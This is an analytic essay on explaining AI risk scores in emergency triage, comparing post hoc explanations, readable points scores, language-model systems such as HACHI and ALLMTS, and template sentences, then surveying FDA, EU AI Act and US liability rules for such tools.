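*Beware explanations from AI in health care* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2021) objects to the explanations themselves. It argues that they usually come from a second, simpler algorithm that imitates the classifier's outputs. The imitation can't be perfect, because a perfect one could replace the classifier. Clinicians who read the explanation believe they understand the classifier when they know only a rough copy of it. The paper calls this "ersatz understanding" and adds that two nearly identical patients may get quite different explanations.

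*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) makes a related objection. As Cinà and colleagues summarize it, explanation methods can help people study a model's general behaviour but not judge a single prediction, because a clinician looking at one case has only intuition to tell a sensible explanation from a bad one.

The point about imitation applies less to SHAP on decision trees, where software calculates the attributions directly from the classifier. The point about single cases still holds, since a nurse cannot tell from an exact attribution of −0.50 to asthma whether the estimate is right for this patient. Cinà and colleagues answer that health records are easier to judge than images. If a method highlights part of a scan, a clinician cannot know what the model detected there, but an entry such as glucose has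 a clear meaning that the clinician can compare with the rest of the case.

*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) replies to all these critics. It argues that human experts' explanations often don't match how they reached their judgements either, and that doctors rely on them anyway. It also cites an experiment in which radiologists' accuracy in finding lung lesions was 4.7 percentage points higher with saliency maps than with the AI's output alone. The radiologists followed more of the AI's correct predictions and overruled more of its wrong ones. But saliency maps are pictures, and in Kayser and colleagues' X-ray experiment, written explanations alone led to over-reliance.

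Hatherley and colleagues also concede that a justification that isn't the real reason can't reliably guide action. In their example, a manager cites lack of money when rejecting a proposal but is really worried about their own role, so finding the money wouldn't change the decision. A language model's explanation might likewise attribute a low triage score to a normal temperature when the score depended on something else. If the temperature then rose, the nurse would expect the score to rise too, but it might not.

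Babic and colleagues want regulators to rely on clinical trials instead of explanations, but they make an exception for systems that ration scarce resources, such as dialysis machines. For those systems, they prefer a model that people can understand from the outset, even if it is less accurate, because fairness calls for clear reasons set in advance. Triage decides who sees the next free doctor, so it seems to fall under the exception. If it does, their argument favours a transparent model over a score with no explanation.

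### Transparent models

Rudin would replace opaque models with readable ones in most high-stakes decisions. The argument depends on the premise that simple models are often about as accurate as complex ones when the data are a table of meaningful entries. When Rudin's team predicted failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. Reading the models let the team correct faults in the data, which helped much more than the choice of algorithm. Rudin proposes banning opaque models for certain decisions wherever a readable one performs equally well. A weaker proposal would require organizations that introduce opaque models to report how accurate readable ones are.

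The simplest readable model is a points score. One that Rudin presents, for the risk of arrest within three years of leaving prison, has five yes-or-no items. Four add a point and one subtracts a point, and the total s gives the risk:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s − 1)))

A total of 1 means a risk of 50%, and a total of 3 means 88.1%. An additive model is similar but can give each input a curve instead of fixed points. With either model, clinicians can see how asthma affects every patient's score and remove the effect if it is dangerous.

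Typing errors are also less likely in scores that need few entries. COMPAS needs more than 130. If 1% of entries are wrong, about 73% of COMPAS forms will contain at least one error, compared with 5% of forms with five entries.

Readable models take expert time to build, and a hospital can't assume that one will perform as well as gradient-boosted trees on its own patients. Grote's *The Allure of Simplicity* treats opacity as a problem only where it stops a model from working in new settings or stops clinicians from making good decisions with it. By that standard, a points score that fails at a second hospital is no improvement on an opaque model, even if clinicians can read it.

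### HACHI

Clinical notes contain endless possible inputs, so building a readable model from them is slow. Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI co-design for clinical prediction models*, give much of this work to a language model. Their system, HACHI, produces a short list of yes-or-no questions, each with a weight. It works in rounds:

1. The language model lists key phrases from past patients' notes, and a statistical program finds which ones go with the outcome.
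2. The language model turns these into candidate questions and answers each question for every patient.
3. Software keeps a new question if it improves the AUC on patients held back from training.
4. Clinicians and data scientists review the results, then change the instructions or the data for the next round.

One test used records of children with head injuries from two California emergency departments, 400 with a brain injury and 400 without. The model was meant to help doctors decide who needs a CT scan.

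| Round | AUC | What the reviewers found | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | One question asked about a brain bleed, which doctors usually learn about from the scan itself | Removed children whose results were already known, which cut the AUC to 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.90 | A normal score for consciousness raised the risk | Required each effect to point in the medically expected direction |
| 3 | 0.90 | The AUC was 0.93 at one site and 0.71 at the other | Gave the sites equal weight |
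| 4 | 0.91 | The AUC was 0.93 and 0.86 at the two sites | Accepted the model |

A bedside explanation would probably not have exposed the first fault. The explanation "A brain bleed raised the estimate" is faithful and medically sensible, so a nurse would have no reason to question it. The reviewers caught the fault by asking how the information got into the notes. The rule they added after the second round would also have blocked a question that treated asthma as protective, though another question, such as one about inhalers, might have reproduced the same pattern.

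The final model uses loss of consciousness, altered mental state, headache, head trauma and normal walking. It caught 91% of brain injuries with a specificity of 81%. PECARN, the most widely used rule for this decision, caught 94% with a specificity of 56% when Feng and colleagues applied it to the same notes. PECARN's designers wanted it to miss very few injuries, so many doctors would not accept missing 9 in 100 injuries in order to do fewer scans.

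In a second test, on kidney injury after surgery, the AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.73 over three rounds and was 0.76 in patients from a later period. An older readable model scored 0.64 to 0.66, and 0.67 in the later period. More complex models did no better than HACHI's in either test, which supports Rudin's premise.

Nobody has yet tested these models on new patients as they arrive. Nearly half the children in the cleaned data had a brain injury, so without recalibration the predicted risks would be far too high in an ordinary department. The reviewers spent only one to two hours on each round. *More Than "Means to an End"* (2026) reports that clinicians' feedback went well beyond what HACHI's developers had expected, but does not establish when or how often people should step in.

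### ALLMTS

Telephone triage nurses work through written guidelines, and a guideline can supply the reason for a decision. Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026), in *ALLMTS*, describe a system in which a language model, GPT-5.2, reads the nurse's note of the call, picks one of 314 guidelines and marks every question in it true or false. The questions are ordered by the urgency of their outcomes, from calling an ambulance down to care at home. Ordinary code then chooses the outcome of the first question marked true, and a nurse can check that one answer against the note, which is about 80 words long.

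| Method, on 566 written cases | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 alone | 47% | 10% | 44% |
| GPT-5.2 with the chosen guideline to read | 90% | 5% | 4% |
| ALLMTS | 95% | 4% | 2% |

Most of the gain came from having the guideline, and working through its questions one at a time added another five points. On a subset of 50 cases, ALLMTS scored 98% and a panel of five nurses scored 94.4%. Janiszewski and colleagues also ran these 50 cases ten times, scoring only the broad level of urgency. ALLMTS was right every time on 47 cases, while GPT-5.2 by itself was right every time on 28.

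These results make the system look better than it is. The guidelines' publisher wrote the cases, each to test one guideline question, and Janiszewski and colleagues acknowledge that this is circular. On two outside sets of cases, accuracy was only 41% and 58%. Clinical experts judged that those cases lacked detail and needed a clarifying question, which ALLMTS can't ask. It also treats anything missing from the note as absent, so if nobody asked a caller about chest pain, the system treats the caller as having none.

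*Multi-agent self-triage system with medical flowcharts* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which the language model asks the questions. The system takes patients through one of 100 American Medical Association flowcharts and asks again if an answer is unclear. With simulated patients, it chose the right flowchart 84.7% of the time and handled 99.1% of replies acceptably. If errors are independent, about 4% of five-question conversations that start on the right flowchart would still include at least one mishandled reply.

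### Withholding a recommendation

A system can also give no recommendation when its evidence is weak or conflicting. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports an experiment in which clinicians judged three cases without AI, then received AI predictions with the unreliable ones either included or withheld. Withholding these reduced the harm from automation bias overall but increased false negatives, the error that triage most needs to avoid. One possible reason is that clinicians take silence as reassurance. A triage screen could instead show that there is no recommendation and give the reason, such as a missing oxygen reading.

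Sometimes it is better to ask for that reading. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) tests whether a language model asks for more information separately from whether it hands the case to a person, because a single "abstain" category can hide which of the two it does.

Abstention can also apply to the explanation. *Trustworthy Retrieval-based Interpretability with Abstention* describes a system called TRIAGE, which is different from Jang and colleagues' model of the same name. Its selector can choose a conventional classifier's output, choose a version enhanced by a language model, or abstain. On five public medical datasets, the conventional output was the most reliable in most cases, and the selector rarely chose the enhanced version.

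### Template sentences

For the invented 71-year-old with asthma, a few lines of code could produce this:

> Risk 8.5%; threshold 10%. Raised by: oxygen saturation 91%, heart rate 118, age 71. Lowered by: asthma on record. Without the asthma contribution: 13.3%, above the threshold.

This takes about 7 seconds to read at 240 words a minute. The earlier faithful paragraph for the same patient takes 18 seconds and adds little except the average risk. Code that copies the direction of each effect from a table will not reverse the effect of asthma to fit common sense.

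The case for a language model is therefore weak for routine explanations. If a strict prompt limits it to the attributions, a template can give the same facts more reliably. Nobody can check any claims it adds under a looser prompt against the classifier. *Improving Explainability and Integrability of Medical AI*, a systematic review, found that clinicians wanted to know which inputs mattered, how certain the result was and what similar cases looked like. A template can show all of these. Another review, *Augmentation or erosion*, cites work that favours safeguards such as displayed uncertainty and fixed escalation rules over written justification alone.

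The reading times below are estimates at the same speed.

| What the nurse gets | Accuracy | Faithfulness | Reading time | Errors it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score and validation record | The classifier's | Gives no reasons | Under 5 seconds | A poor record for patients like this one |
| Template sentences | The classifier's | Matches the attributions exactly | About 7 seconds | A wrong entry or a surprising effect |
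| Points score or additive model | Sometimes equal to complex models | Complete, because the formula is the model | A few seconds for a short score | Bad effects, visible before launch |
| Score withheld when evidence conflicts | Depends on the nurse for withheld cases | Gives no reasons | Under 5 seconds | Missing or conflicting data |
| Guideline run by a language model | 95% on its own cases, 41% and 58% on others | Exact rule, but possibly wrong answers | About 25 seconds, with the note | A misread note |
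| Language-model explanation | The classifier's | Needs checking | About 18 seconds | The same as a template, if faithful |

A template with a validation record is the sensible starting point for most departments. A points score or additive model is better if it proves as accurate on the hospital's own patients.

### What free text can add

A template can't answer a question its designers didn't foresee. A nurse might ask what the risk would be if the asthma entry were a mistake, and a language model could rerun the classifier without the entry and report the result. Babic and colleagues recommend letting users vary the inputs like this, though a button beside each input would be enough for that. Free text is more useful when no button covers the question, as when a nurse asks whether the score takes into account a daughter's remark that her father seems confused.

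*RAG-Enhanced LLMs for Interactive Explainability in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Mannocci, Naretto and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that clinicians can question in this way, but reports only preliminary experiments. GutGPT also answered follow-up questions, but its published reports do not give the number of correct decisions. None of these studies shows that answering a nurse's questions improves triage.

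There is more evidence that nurses need prompts for missing information than that they need explanations of the score. ALLMTS failed on cases that lacked detail, and the five models tested by You and colleagues seldom detected when they needed more information. A language model that prompted the nurse for a missing fact before the classifier ran might help the patient more than one that explained the score afterwards, but it would have to get much better at detecting what is missing.

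A hospital could learn what its nurses need by giving them the template and a box for questions, then reading what they type. If most of their questions are about a changed entry, a button will be enough.

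## What the law requires a clinician to be able to check

A hospital may need to give nurses an explanation for legal reasons, even if it does little to improve their decisions. In the US, some decision-support software is exempt from regulation as a medical device if clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they need not rely mainly on the software. The EU has no such exemption for emergency triage systems. It classes them as high-risk and will require suppliers to make them understandable to their users.

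### The four US criteria

Congress created the US exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. Evans and Ossorio (2018) asked in *The Challenge of Regulating Clinical Decision Support Software After 21st Century Cures* whether the standard was workable and whether software could give explanations a doctor can understand. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, published its first final interpretation in 2022. According to Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026), critics argued that this interpretation imposed conditions with no basis in the statute. FDA replaced the 2022 version on 6 January 2026 and made a small correction to the new one on 29 January.

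The current version, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), is not binding, and a company may take another approach that satisfies the statute. Software has to meet all four criteria to be exempt.

| What the statute requires of the software | A classifier that uses one set of vital signs at triage |
|---|---|
| It does not analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a pattern or signal from a monitoring device | Passes |
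| It displays or analyses medical information, about the patient or in general | Probably passes |
| It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment | Probably fails, because FDA excludes specific outputs and directives |
| It lets the professional independently review the basis for the recommendation, so as not to rely primarily on it | Fails on FDA's reading, because the decision is urgent |

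Whether software meets the first criterion can depend on a small difference in its inputs. FDA treats vital signs taken once at a visit as medical information, but repeated readings as a pattern. A classifier that runs once on the nurse's first measurements therefore meets the criterion, while one that keeps rescoring people in the waiting room from a monitor does not. FDA lists software that analyses hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings to detect deterioration as an example of a device. Software can meet the criterion if it uses a doctor's written report of a heart tracing, but not if it uses the tracing itself.

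For the second criterion, FDA looks for information whose relevance to care is supported by well-understood and accepted sources. Age, main complaint and oxygen saturation easily qualify. The "unclear" exercise entries in the Alabama study of mental health emergencies would be harder to defend.

### Risk scores, single recommendations and urgent decisions

Under the 2022 guidance, software failed the third criterion if it gave a risk score for a specific condition, or one recommendation instead of a list of options. Such software still fails the criterion, but FDA no longer intends to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. FDA could withdraw this policy without any change in the statute.

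FDA pairs examples that show where the restraint stops.

| FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | FDA does |
|---|---|
| Risk of future cardiovascular events | Risk of a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours |
| Risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Risk of death during surgery or the hospital stay, from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate escalation |
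| One recommended care pathway for chronic low back pain | The same for acute back pain after an injury |

Emergency triage belongs in the right-hand column. Nguyen judged the ESI by deaths and intensive-care admissions within 24 hours, and a classifier trained on that outcome would have the same time horizon as FDA's cardiovascular example. FDA also regulates two types of software that are even closer to emergency triage: software that sends an alert when it detects a life-threatening condition such as sepsis, and a stroke triage algorithm that indicates whether to transfer a patient to a major stroke center.

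FDA now objects to urgent uses mainly under the fourth criterion. The 29 January correction deleted a leftover reference to time-critical decisions from the discussion of the third criterion, although FDA still cites urgency under both in many of its examples. FDA reasons that a clinician making a critical, time-sensitive decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation, and that automation bias increases under time pressure.

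A classifier that recommends an emergency priority is very likely a device in the US, however good its explanation. A company could object that the statute does not mention time, and that a nurse can read a template sentence in about seven seconds. That argument has some force against non-binding guidance, but a nurse learns from the sentence only which inputs affected the estimate. To review the recommendation, the nurse must also judge whether the classifier works for patients like this one, and few nurses could do that with a queue waiting. The company might add that most triage patients are in no immediate danger, but it would be selling the tool to identify the patients who are.

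### Whether an unfaithful explanation allows review

The quality of the explanation can decide the matter for a slower decision, such as planning care from a one-year risk of death. To meet the review criterion, FDA recommends that the software or its labelling cover:

- the intended use, users and patients
- the required inputs and how to obtain them
- how the developers built and tested the algorithm, on what data and with what results
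- relevant facts about this patient, including missing or unexpected data

A developer can write nearly all of this once, without a language model, because only the last item changes from patient to patient. FDA also wants clinicians to understand how the software applied its logic to the individual patient. In one of its examples, software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram fails the criterion partly because clinicians get no information about the key variables that influenced the recommendations.

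A generated paragraph could fill that gap if it names the variables that drove the classifier's estimate. Otherwise, the clinician reviews reasons that had no part in the estimate. A nurse who read that asthma had raised the invented 71-year-old's estimate could agree with every sentence and still not know the basis of the recommendation. On the plain meaning of the statute, such an explanation does not enable independent review.

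The statute's test is what the software is *intended* to do, so a developer who built the explanation layer in good faith and found few errors could argue that an occasional false sentence doesn't change its purpose. That defence seems reasonable for rare, random mistakes, but it is much weaker if the developer knew that the language model tended to reverse surprising effects, or never compared the explanations with the attributions.

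FDA's recommendations include no test of whether an explanation matches the model. FDA notes that some developers may need usability testing to show that they meet the criterion, but clinicians in a usability test could find an unfaithful explanation clear, so a developer would need the faithfulness tests as well. Even a faithful explanation can defeat the purpose of the criterion if it makes clinicians more willing to accept the advice, as written explanations did in Kayser and colleagues' X-ray experiment.

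### Emergency triage under the EU AI Act

Annex III of the EU's AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI, including "emergency healthcare patient triage systems" (point 5(d), as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu). A supplier can claim an exception for a system that does only a narrow or preparatory task, but not for one that profiles people. Profiling includes predicting people's health, which a triage classifier does. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), released for consultation in May, cover how to apply these categories.

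The main duties are in Articles 13, 14 and 26, which Hannes Snellman's *High-risk AI systems* reproduces, and in Article 86.

| Article | Who has the duty | What it means for a triage system |
|---|---|---|
| 13, transparency | Supplier | The hospital can interpret the output and use it properly. Instructions cover accuracy, known limits and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups. |
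| 14, human oversight | Supplier, with measures the hospital may carry out | Nurses can understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it. |
| 26, use | Hospital | Trained staff with authority oversee the system. The hospital monitors it, keeps its logs for at least six months and tells patients that it is in use. |
| 86, explanation | Hospital | A patient whom a decision has seriously affected can ask what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. |

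None of these articles requires a written explanation for the nurse at each visit. Template sentences and a clear validation record could satisfy Article 13 just as well as generated prose. An unfaithful generated explanation would count against the supplier, since Article 14 requires that nurses be able to interpret the output correctly.

Article 14 also requires that the system allow the people overseeing it to remain aware of their possible tendency to over-rely on its output, known as automation bias. The article's stated aim is to prevent or minimize risks to health and safety. A supplier that takes this aim seriously would test how often nurses follow wrong advice and change the interface if they do so too often. Read narrowly, though, the requirement could be met with little more than a training slide or a line on the screen.

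The right to an explanation belongs to the patient. Suppose the 71-year-old waited three hours at the lower priority and came to harm. The hospital would have to explain that a classifier recommended the lower priority, that a nurse accepted it, and what the decision was mainly based on. It would do better to write this explanation from saved records of the inputs, the attributions and the classifier version than from the paragraph shown to the nurse, which would give the patient a false account if it was unfaithful.

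### Dates and medical-device law

Most of these duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules, which had been due to start in August 2026. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*. It is less clear when patients can use the right to an explanation, because Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed duties. Hospitals already have to support their staff's understanding of AI, though the Omnibus made that duty less strict.

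A triage classifier can count as high-risk in two ways. According to *High-risk AI systems*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, an AI system also counts as high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product that needs an outside assessment under certain EU laws, including the Medical Devices Regulation. Most software that informs diagnosis or treatment needs such an assessment, so a commercial triage classifier will probably qualify both ways.

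Under Recital 18 of the Omnibus, the supplier should follow the product law's procedure in that case, so the body that assesses the classifier as a medical device also checks it against the AI Act. The recital does not specify which of the two dates applies. A cautious supplier would plan for the earlier date, in 2027, because it covers Annex III uses, which include triage.

Two other provisions in the European Union's text could affect suppliers. The Commission can limit particular AI Act duties where product law already gives equivalent protection, so some of the duties in the table may shrink for medical devices. Bodies that assess medical devices can assess high-risk AI under their existing status for only 18 months from 27 July 2026, which is until late January 2028, eight weeks after the earlier deadline. Those without a new designation by then will have to stop assessing high-risk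 AI.

A hospital that builds a classifier for its own patients may avoid an outside assessment under medical-device law, but it would still be running an emergency triage system under Annex III and would have the supplier's duties as well as its own. How to regulate home-built models is also unsettled in the US. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports a proposal by Scott Gottlieb, a former head of FDA, that Congress write separate rules for models that academic medical centers develop and use. Gottlieb thinks these models should be neither regulated as commercial devices nor left unregulated.

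### Discrimination and health-record rules in the US

Two further US rules apply whether or not the software is a device. The first prohibits discrimination through "patient care decision support tools" in health programs that receive federal money, and so covers nearly every US hospital. eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024), the government's continuously updated text, defines such a tool as any automated or non-automated method that supports clinical decisions, which is broad enough to include the ESI on paper. The text was still in force in July 2026.

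In addition to the ban, Section 92.210 (reproduced in AGORA's *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*) gives a hospital an ongoing duty to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability. The hospital must also make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool it identifies. Both duties have applied since May 2025, and a copy of the rule at CustomsMobile (2024) still included them in February 2026.

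Triage classifiers almost always use age, so a hospital has to identify any it uses. As worded, the duty to reduce risk then covers any discrimination from the tool's use, not just age discrimination. Even if the classifier omits race, the hospital should therefore check whether it under-triages Black patients. The explanations need checking too, because they could mislead nurses more often about one group even if the classifier passed every fairness test. In Van den Bulck and colleagues' employment data, GPT-4o mini misreported the most important input more often for women than for men.

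The second rule applies to federally certified electronic health records. In January 2025, 45 CFR 170.315(b)(11) replaced an older decision-support criterion, which covered prompts based on data such as problem lists, laboratory tests and vital signs. Under the new criterion, when the company that makes the record software supplies a predictive tool, users must be able to see 31 items of information about it, including its purpose, its training data, whether it uses race or age, how it performed in outside tests and how often the company updates it.

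Like the information FDA recommends for independent review, this list describes the tool as a whole and does not require reasons for an individual patient's score. Health-record software companies have to disclose this information only for tools they supply themselves. A hospital that connects its own classifier to the record gets a place to enter the information, but nobody has to fill it in.

The health-record rule's future is much less secure than the discrimination rule's. In December 2025 the federal health-technology office proposed removing the disclosure requirements, which it calls model cards, as part of a wider cut in certification rules. A hospital buying a triage tool should put the same 31 items in the contract, so that it gets the information even if the office removes the requirements.

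### Changing the language model or its prompt

A supplier can replace the language model or edit its prompt without changing the classifier. If the language model only writes the explanations, the recommended priority stays the same for every patient, but the evidence on faithfulness suggests that the explanations can change in accuracy. Given the same attributions, some language models describe far more effects in the wrong direction than others do, and even adding sample explanations to a prompt can make the texts less accurate. If the language model also extracts data from notes, replacing it can change the classifier's inputs and therefore the priority.

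Under existing US rules, the maker of a cleared device needs a new clearance for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A new model whose explanations reverse more effects could meet that test, but a new font would not. Although one product can contain both device and non-device functions, a supplier would find it hard to argue that the explanation is a separate function that FDA doesn't regulate, because its purpose is to help a nurse decide whether to accept the device's recommendation.

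In August 2026, FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, the kind that writes text. *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a summary by the law firm Arnold & Porter, lists models, prompts, retrieval strategies and guardrails among the parts that may change after approval. FDA is considering responses to such changes that range from a note in the manufacturer's quality records to FDA authorization before the change. It also asks how a manufacturer should detect that an outside company has updated the underlying model.

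FDA's paper proposes evaluating the final device as configured for real use, "and not the foundation model standing alone" (quoted in RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating genAI devices*). Under that approach, the prompt is part of the product. But FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* stresses that the paper is neither guidance nor a change of policy. RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 comments with widely differing advice. Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026) reports that AI is among the agency's guidance priorities for fiscal year 2027.

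A manufacturer can avoid a new application for every update by submitting a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes and how the manufacturer will test them. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) covers these plans, which FDA authorizes along with the device. Mondaq's *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices* notes that the company must carry out the changes exactly as planned. A plan for an explanation layer could allow a move to a newer version of the same language model if the new explanations pass a set faithfulness test, but it could hardly cover a model that its developer changes without notice.

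The EU AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the supplier did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's purpose. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the term in the context of the amended Act. A prompt that newly allows the language model to suggest treatment would probably qualify. A hospital that makes such a change itself takes on the supplier's duties, which could happen if a doctor rewrites the prompt.

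The AI Act generally exempts high-risk systems that were in use before its rules start, but an update that significantly changes a system's design ends the exemption. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed, according to the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. If a hospital installs a triage system in 2027 and replaces its language model in 2029, the whole system may then have to comply.

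The safest course in either jurisdiction is to keep the language model on one version, treat the prompt as controlled software, and retest after any change. If an outside company hosts the model, the supplier can also rerun 100 stored prompts every week and use code to compare the texts with the attributions. Suppose 1% of texts are normally faulty and an unannounced update raises that to 10%. If errors are independent, an alarm triggered by five or more faulty texts would detect the update in its first week about 98% of the time, and would give a false alarm in about 1 week in 300. The hospital could then switch to template sentences until the supplier has fixed the problem, provided the language model doesn't help prepare the classifier's inputs.

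## Who is responsible when the recommendation is wrong

The fifth premise is that dividing the work between a classifier and a language model keeps accountability clear. Testing this premise requires separating four kinds of responsibility. Suppose the invented 71-year-old with asthma waits at the lower priority and collapses. Causal responsibility belongs to everything that made a difference to the outcome, including the classifier and a full department. Moral blame belongs only to people who could reasonably have acted better. Legal liability is a duty to pay compensation, which the law sometimes imposes on someone who did nothing blameworthy. The duty to give an account requires someone to find out what happened and explain it to the patient, even if nobody is to blame or owes compensation.

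A bad outcome does not prove that the score was wrong. If a perfectly calibrated classifier gives a group of patients an 8.5% risk, about one in twelve of them will deteriorate. An investigator has to look at many similar patients before blaming the classifier.

### Gaps, crumple zones and liability sinks

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that nobody can predict how a machine that learns will behave, so it would be wrong to hold its manufacturer or operator responsible for what it does. He concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept a responsibility gap, meaning harm for which nobody can rightly be held responsible.

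Whoever releases a triage system with a known error rate can be held responsible for that rate. An XGBoost classifier does not learn between updates, and it gives the same output for the same inputs. The company that makes it can't foresee every patient, but it can measure how often the classifier is wrong and look for dangerous patterns before selling it. A company also can't predict each sentence a language model will write, but it can check several hundred and count the errors.

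*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people may blame a human operator who had little control over an automated system. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. EPIC, an organization for ethnographers, summarizes a moral crumple zone as protecting the technology at the operator's expense. A triage nurse is in this position when the fault lies somewhere they can't see, such as a broken data link. The description fits less well when the nurse can see the warning. In the 71-year-old's case, the nurse measured an oxygen saturation and a heart rate that were both outside the ESI's limits.

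Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, use "liability sink" to mean a clinician who absorbs legal liability for a system's errors without having had much say in its recommendations. Writing about the UK, they argue that patients sue the clinician because proving a defect in software is difficult and expensive. The employer usually pays because it is legally responsible for its employees' negligence, but a court must first find the employee at fault. A nurse's burden is therefore mostly the finding of fault, along with the depression and anxiety that Lawton and colleagues say can follow such incidents.

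They would prefer systems that show predictions or relevant data instead of a recommendation, so that clinicians make a decision they understand. An explanation layer can strengthen the case against the nurse, even though it might seem to provide that understanding. If the screen showed that the risk would be above the threshold without the asthma entry, a lawyer could argue that the nurse had a written warning. An unfaithful explanation is worse, because it misdescribes the recommendation while making it seem that the nurse understood it.

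### Four errors

Suppose one company sells the classifier together with the explanation layer, and pays a second company for the language model.

The score may be wrong even though the explanation is faithful. The 71-year-old gets a score of 8.5%, but 13% of similar patients with asthma deteriorate, and the text correctly reports that asthma lowered the estimate. The classifier company could have found this pattern by reviewing the effect of each input before launch, and the hospital could have found it by checking calibration among patients with asthma. The language-model supplier could not have prevented the error, because its text was accurate. The nurse might reasonably have raised the priority, given the odd sentence about asthma and two abnormal vital signs. But the company and the hospital deserve most of the blame, because they had months to look for the problem across thousands of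 patients, while the nurse had minutes to notice it in one.

A correct score can come with an invented reason. Suppose another patient has a risk of 24%, mainly because of low oxygen and fast breathing, and the nurse correctly raises the priority. The generated explanation adds that this looks like an asthma attack. The doctor treats the patient for asthma, which delays by an hour the scan that finds a blood clot in the lung. An audit of triage levels would find no error. Without seeing the attributions, the nurse could not have known that the reason was invented, but the doctor should still have considered other diagnoses. The classifier company could have banned diagnoses in the prompt and blocked any text that contained one. The hospital could have tested for invented reasons or used template sentences. The language-model supplier could have warned its customers that the model invents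 reasons, but it controlled neither the prompt nor the screen.

Missing data can make a score too low without the explanation mentioning the gap. For example, a nurse records an oxygen saturation of 88%, but a link between two computer systems fails and the classifier receives a blank. In the training data, most patients with a blank looked well, so the classifier returns a risk of 4%. According to the explanation, no vital sign raised the estimate, which is true but misleading. The nurse does not know that the classifier never received the reading. The hospital could have monitored its data for blanks, and the classifier company could have withheld the score or had code print "oxygen saturation missing". The language model failed only if its prompt listed the reading as missing, because otherwise it could not have reported the gap.

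Finally, the nurse may override a score that was right. Suppose the risk is 18% and the explanation is faithful, but the nurse chooses the lower priority because the patient seems anxious rather than ill, and the patient collapses. Neither company did anything wrong, and the nurse's decision caused the delay. But 82 of every 100 patients with that score would have been fine, and the hospital wants nurses to overrule the classifier when they have information it lacks. If the nurse had a good reason, the decision was sound despite the result. The hospital could have asked for a second opinion whenever a nurse lowered the priority of a high-risk patient. It also shares the blame if its nurses had learned to ignore the tool because of frequent false alarms.

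### Negligence and product claims in the United States

A US patient who sues a nurse normally has to prove negligence. This means showing that the nurse owed a duty of care, fell short of what a reasonably careful nurse would have done in the circumstances, and so caused the injury. At triage, the circumstances include the queue and what was on the screen. The patient can also argue that the hospital itself was negligent, for example because it never tested the classifier on its own patients.

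Claims against software companies are harder. The claimant first has to show that what caused the harm is a "product", as the law firm Reed Smith points out. In a policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, Guha and Mello add that software is intangible and opaque, which makes it difficult to hold developers liable under traditional rules (Stanford HAI, 2024). They reviewed 803 court cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries from AI and other software, some of them outside health care. The claims generally concerned defective software for managing care or resources, doctors' use of software in making decisions, or faulty software inside medical devices. A triage classifier both allocates resources and advises on care, so a patient could sue over a defect in it or over how a nurse used it.

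Neither of the two closest reported cases involves a triage nurse. In *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems*, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks*, the court relied on the licence for a heart-disease prevention program, which left final responsibility for interpreting scans with the clinic. A triage company could add a similar clause stating that the nurse makes the final decision. That clause would be accurate even if the nurse had no fair chance to catch the error.

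The other case is *Winters v. OpenAI*, filed in July 2026. The News International's *OpenAI sued after ChatGPT's health advice led to medical emergency, lawsuit claims* (2026) reports the allegation that ChatGPT discouraged a 55-year-old Florida man from seeking urgent care for a clot in his lung. ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care* notes that the suit applies ordinary product-liability law to a chatbot and has joined other ChatGPT suits in San Francisco. If such a claim succeeds, the supplier of a language model that writes triage explanations will have more reason to worry about liability. The supplier could still reply that ChatGPT advised this man directly, whereas a triage explanation goes through a nurse.

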